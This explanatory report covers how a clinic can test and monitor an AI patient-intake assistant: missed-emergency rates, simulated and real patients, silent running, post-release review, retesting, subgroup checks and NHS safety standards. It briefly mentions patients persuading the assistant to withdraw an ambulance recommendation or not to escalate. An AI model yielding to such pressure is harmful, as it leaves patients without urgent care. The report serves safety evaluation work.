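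The conversion assumes that the test emergencies resemble real ones. Test writers like difficult cases. An assistant might miss 1% of textbook emergencies but 15% of unusual ones, so it would miss 8% in a test split evenly between the two. If only a fifth of the clinic's real emergencies are unusual, it would be expected to miss 3.8% of them overall. The clinic may have to estimate that share from its own records, and it should publish the two rates separately in case the estimate is wrong.

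### Who should play the patient?

A clinic can use fixed scripts, actors, AI-simulated patients or real patients whose messages the assistant reads silently while staff do the work.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | Comparing versions on identical facts | The script may have no answer to an unexpected question |
| Actors | Finding out whether the assistant can draw facts out of a person | Cost, and actors aren't ill or frightened |
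| AI-simulated patients | Running thousands of conversations to look for failures | They differ from people in ways that can change the result |
| Silent running | Judging urgency in the clinic's real mix of cases | Patients answer the staff's questions, not the assistant's |

#### How faithful are simulated patients?

AI-simulated patients keep to their assigned facts fairly well. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), an AI judge rated 96.6% of 8,210 medical details as accurate to the patient's profile. But in a sample of 100 conversations, human annotators found 109 details that the profile didn't support, mostly minor symptoms and common medicines, while the AI judge found 76. Many such additions are harmless, but for a 58-year-old with an aching jaw, an invented headache could suggest giant cell arteritis and change the correct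 triage advice.

The way researchers build a simulated patient strongly affects how often it makes errors. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. They flagged at least one error in 16 of 30 interviews when the model had only the raw case and an instruction to play the role, and in 4 of 30 when it had a carefully structured profile. The study didn't test whether the patients with structured profiles were equivalent to real ones.

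Models playing patients are less convincing in how they talk than in the facts they give. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, had ten models answer the doctors' questions from 21 recorded consultations in which actors had played patients with breathing problems. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. Two models came close, but several wrote around 40 words and one wrote 90. All ten used fewer hesitations and fillers than the actors, and their replies stayed closer to the question.

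A simulated patient who gives long, relevant answers probably makes intake look easier than it is. She may also be less likely than a real patient to interrupt a question about dates with a remark about something else. *VeriSim* (2026) tested models on simulated patients who communicated less clearly, whom human evaluators rated 4.05 out of 5 for realism. One medical model's score fell from 78.4 to 62.8 with these patients, and a smaller model's fell from 64.2 to 41.8.

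The choice of model to play the user can change the result of a simulated test. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a customer service agent on retail tasks and found that its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. Simulation also underestimated the agent on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks that the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of real American users, but on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Findings from retail may not apply to health care, but in the medical scenarios that Bean and colleagues used, simulated users' scores for naming relevant conditions had no relationship with real people's scores.

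Simulated patients are good for finding failures but poor for estimating how often failures will occur. If a simulated patient persuades an assistant to withdraw an ambulance recommendation, the clinic has found a real fault, even if the conversation was stilted. The clinic learns much less from 1,000 simulated conversations that reveal no faults.

A clinic can check its patient simulator before relying on it. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 conversations and judged whether a real patient could plausibly have said each line, and whether vague or disoriented patients stayed in character. Mittal and colleagues had local staff compare simulated patients with samples of earlier real conversations. The researchers also had to script resistance explicitly, because simulated users tend to be unrealistically cooperative.

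#### Silent running and the first real patients

In silent running, the assistant reads each conversation between a patient and a member of staff and records the disposition it would have chosen. This tests it on real messages, including their spelling mistakes, without exposing patients to its errors. Staff shouldn't see its answer, or their decisions will no longer be an independent comparison. The clinic can also have the assistant write the next message at any point in the conversation and check that message against the scope. But the patient never replies to it, so silent running can't show whether the assistant would have drifted out of scope or whether its own questions would have uncovered a red flag.

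Only a live trial can show that, and a clinician should watch the first conversations, ready to intervene. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early trials of AI decision support. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups contributed to it, and it concentrates on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Under the checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, researchers should describe the intended patients and users, and how the system will fit into the existing care pathway. For an intake assistant, that should include who receives alerts overnight. The guideline sets no acceptable rate of missed emergencies, so the clinic must choose one.

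### Watching the assistant after release

A clinic has to look for missed emergencies among the conversations that the assistant did not escalate, but a small random sample will probably contain none. The invented assistant A, for instance, missed 15 emergencies in 8,500 such conversations. If the clinic read 300 of the 8,500 at random, it would have a nearly 60% chance of finding no missed emergencies.

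The clinic could find more misses by reading more of the riskier conversations, such as those in which the patient mentioned breathing or the chest, asked whether to worry, or withdrew a symptom. If 850 such conversations contained 12 of the 15 misses, a sample of 300 of them would contain about four. The clinic should still read some of the other conversations at random, since a patient may describe an emergency in words nobody thought to search for. When it estimates the overall miss rate, it must weight each group by its share of all conversations.

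Later hospital records can reveal more conversations that the assistant should have escalated. The measures that Vainio and colleagues collected from studies of telephone triage include later use of health services, emergency visits, hospital admissions, waiting times and whether patients followed the advice. A clinic could look for patients who went to an emergency department or were admitted within, say, two days of a conversation that wasn't escalated, and have a clinician read each transcript. Whether patients go to hospital depends partly on the assistant's advice, so these records are better for finding cases to review than for calculating an error rate.

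Patient satisfaction is a poor safety measure. Mittal and colleagues point out that a patient who has talked the assistant out of escalating will probably find its reply helpful. Vainio and colleagues cite evidence that satisfied callers are also more likely to follow the advice, which makes pleasant but wrong reassurance especially dangerous.

#### Retesting after changes

A change to the model, instructions, guardrails or routing rules can undo an earlier fix, so the assistant should be retested after each change, before patients use the new version. In the Kenyan service, the scope score of the chatbot built on MedGemma, Google's medical model, fell during two rounds of revisions before recovering in the last, although a software fault affected the earlier scores. Each round of simulated conversations took only a few hours, so there is little reason to skip one.

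The clinic should keep a fixed set of cases for comparing versions and add new cases separately. The Kenyan test grew from 15 scenarios to 55 as the team found failures. This made the test more thorough, but it also means that the ChatGPT version's early scope score of 40% can't be compared directly with its later score of 95%. Where the contract allows, the clinic should also stop the developer from replacing the model automatically, because it can't retest the assistant after a change it doesn't know about.

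#### Checks on groups of patients

An acceptable average can hide a dangerous result for one group. The chatbot built on MedGemma for the Indian screening programme routed every English conversation correctly, but in Hindi and mixed Hindi-English it repeatedly missed phrases such as "only for a week", which could decide whether someone was eligible. In the retail study, Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates with simulated users differed from those with real users by an average of 20.3 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. A clinic that tests only with simulated patients could therefore miss a problem in the group it is checking.

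The rule of three applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 30 of 300 test emergencies involve patients over 80, an assistant that catches all 30 could still miss up to about 10% of emergencies in that age group. The clinic should add test emergencies for the groups it worries about most, such as older patients and those writing in a second language.

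#### Incidents and the NHS standards

Staff and patients need an easy way to report a bad conversation. Each report should preserve the transcript, the versions of the model and its instructions, and the log of alerts, because a routing fault and a model error can look the same in the transcript. The clinic can then add the case to its test set.

England already has safety standards that cover much of this work. DCB0129 applies to the makers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that makers must manage clinical risks and keep safety documents throughout development, and must appoint a clinical safety officer. Organisations that deploy the software must assess and manage the risks in their own setting. A joint test of scope and escalation would fit into the safety documents,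 although the standards don't require one.

Sources differ on their legal force. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the guidance is legally required. The review says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created powers to make compliance compulsory, including for IT suppliers, and NHS England expects them to be used for future versions.

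The current versions date from 2018. In *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, Khozam (2025) argues that they assume software behaves consistently and that testing reveals all its risks, and that neither assumption holds for a language model. NHS England's focus groups also identified gaps in AI governance and in monitoring after release. NHS England consulted on revisions until 11 September 2026.

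Better standards will help only if organisations follow them. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports that researchers concluded NHS organisations in England are "systematically failing to comply" with existing standards. Their survey left out primary care, where many patients will meet an intake assistant, so it doesn't show whether family doctors' practices do any better.
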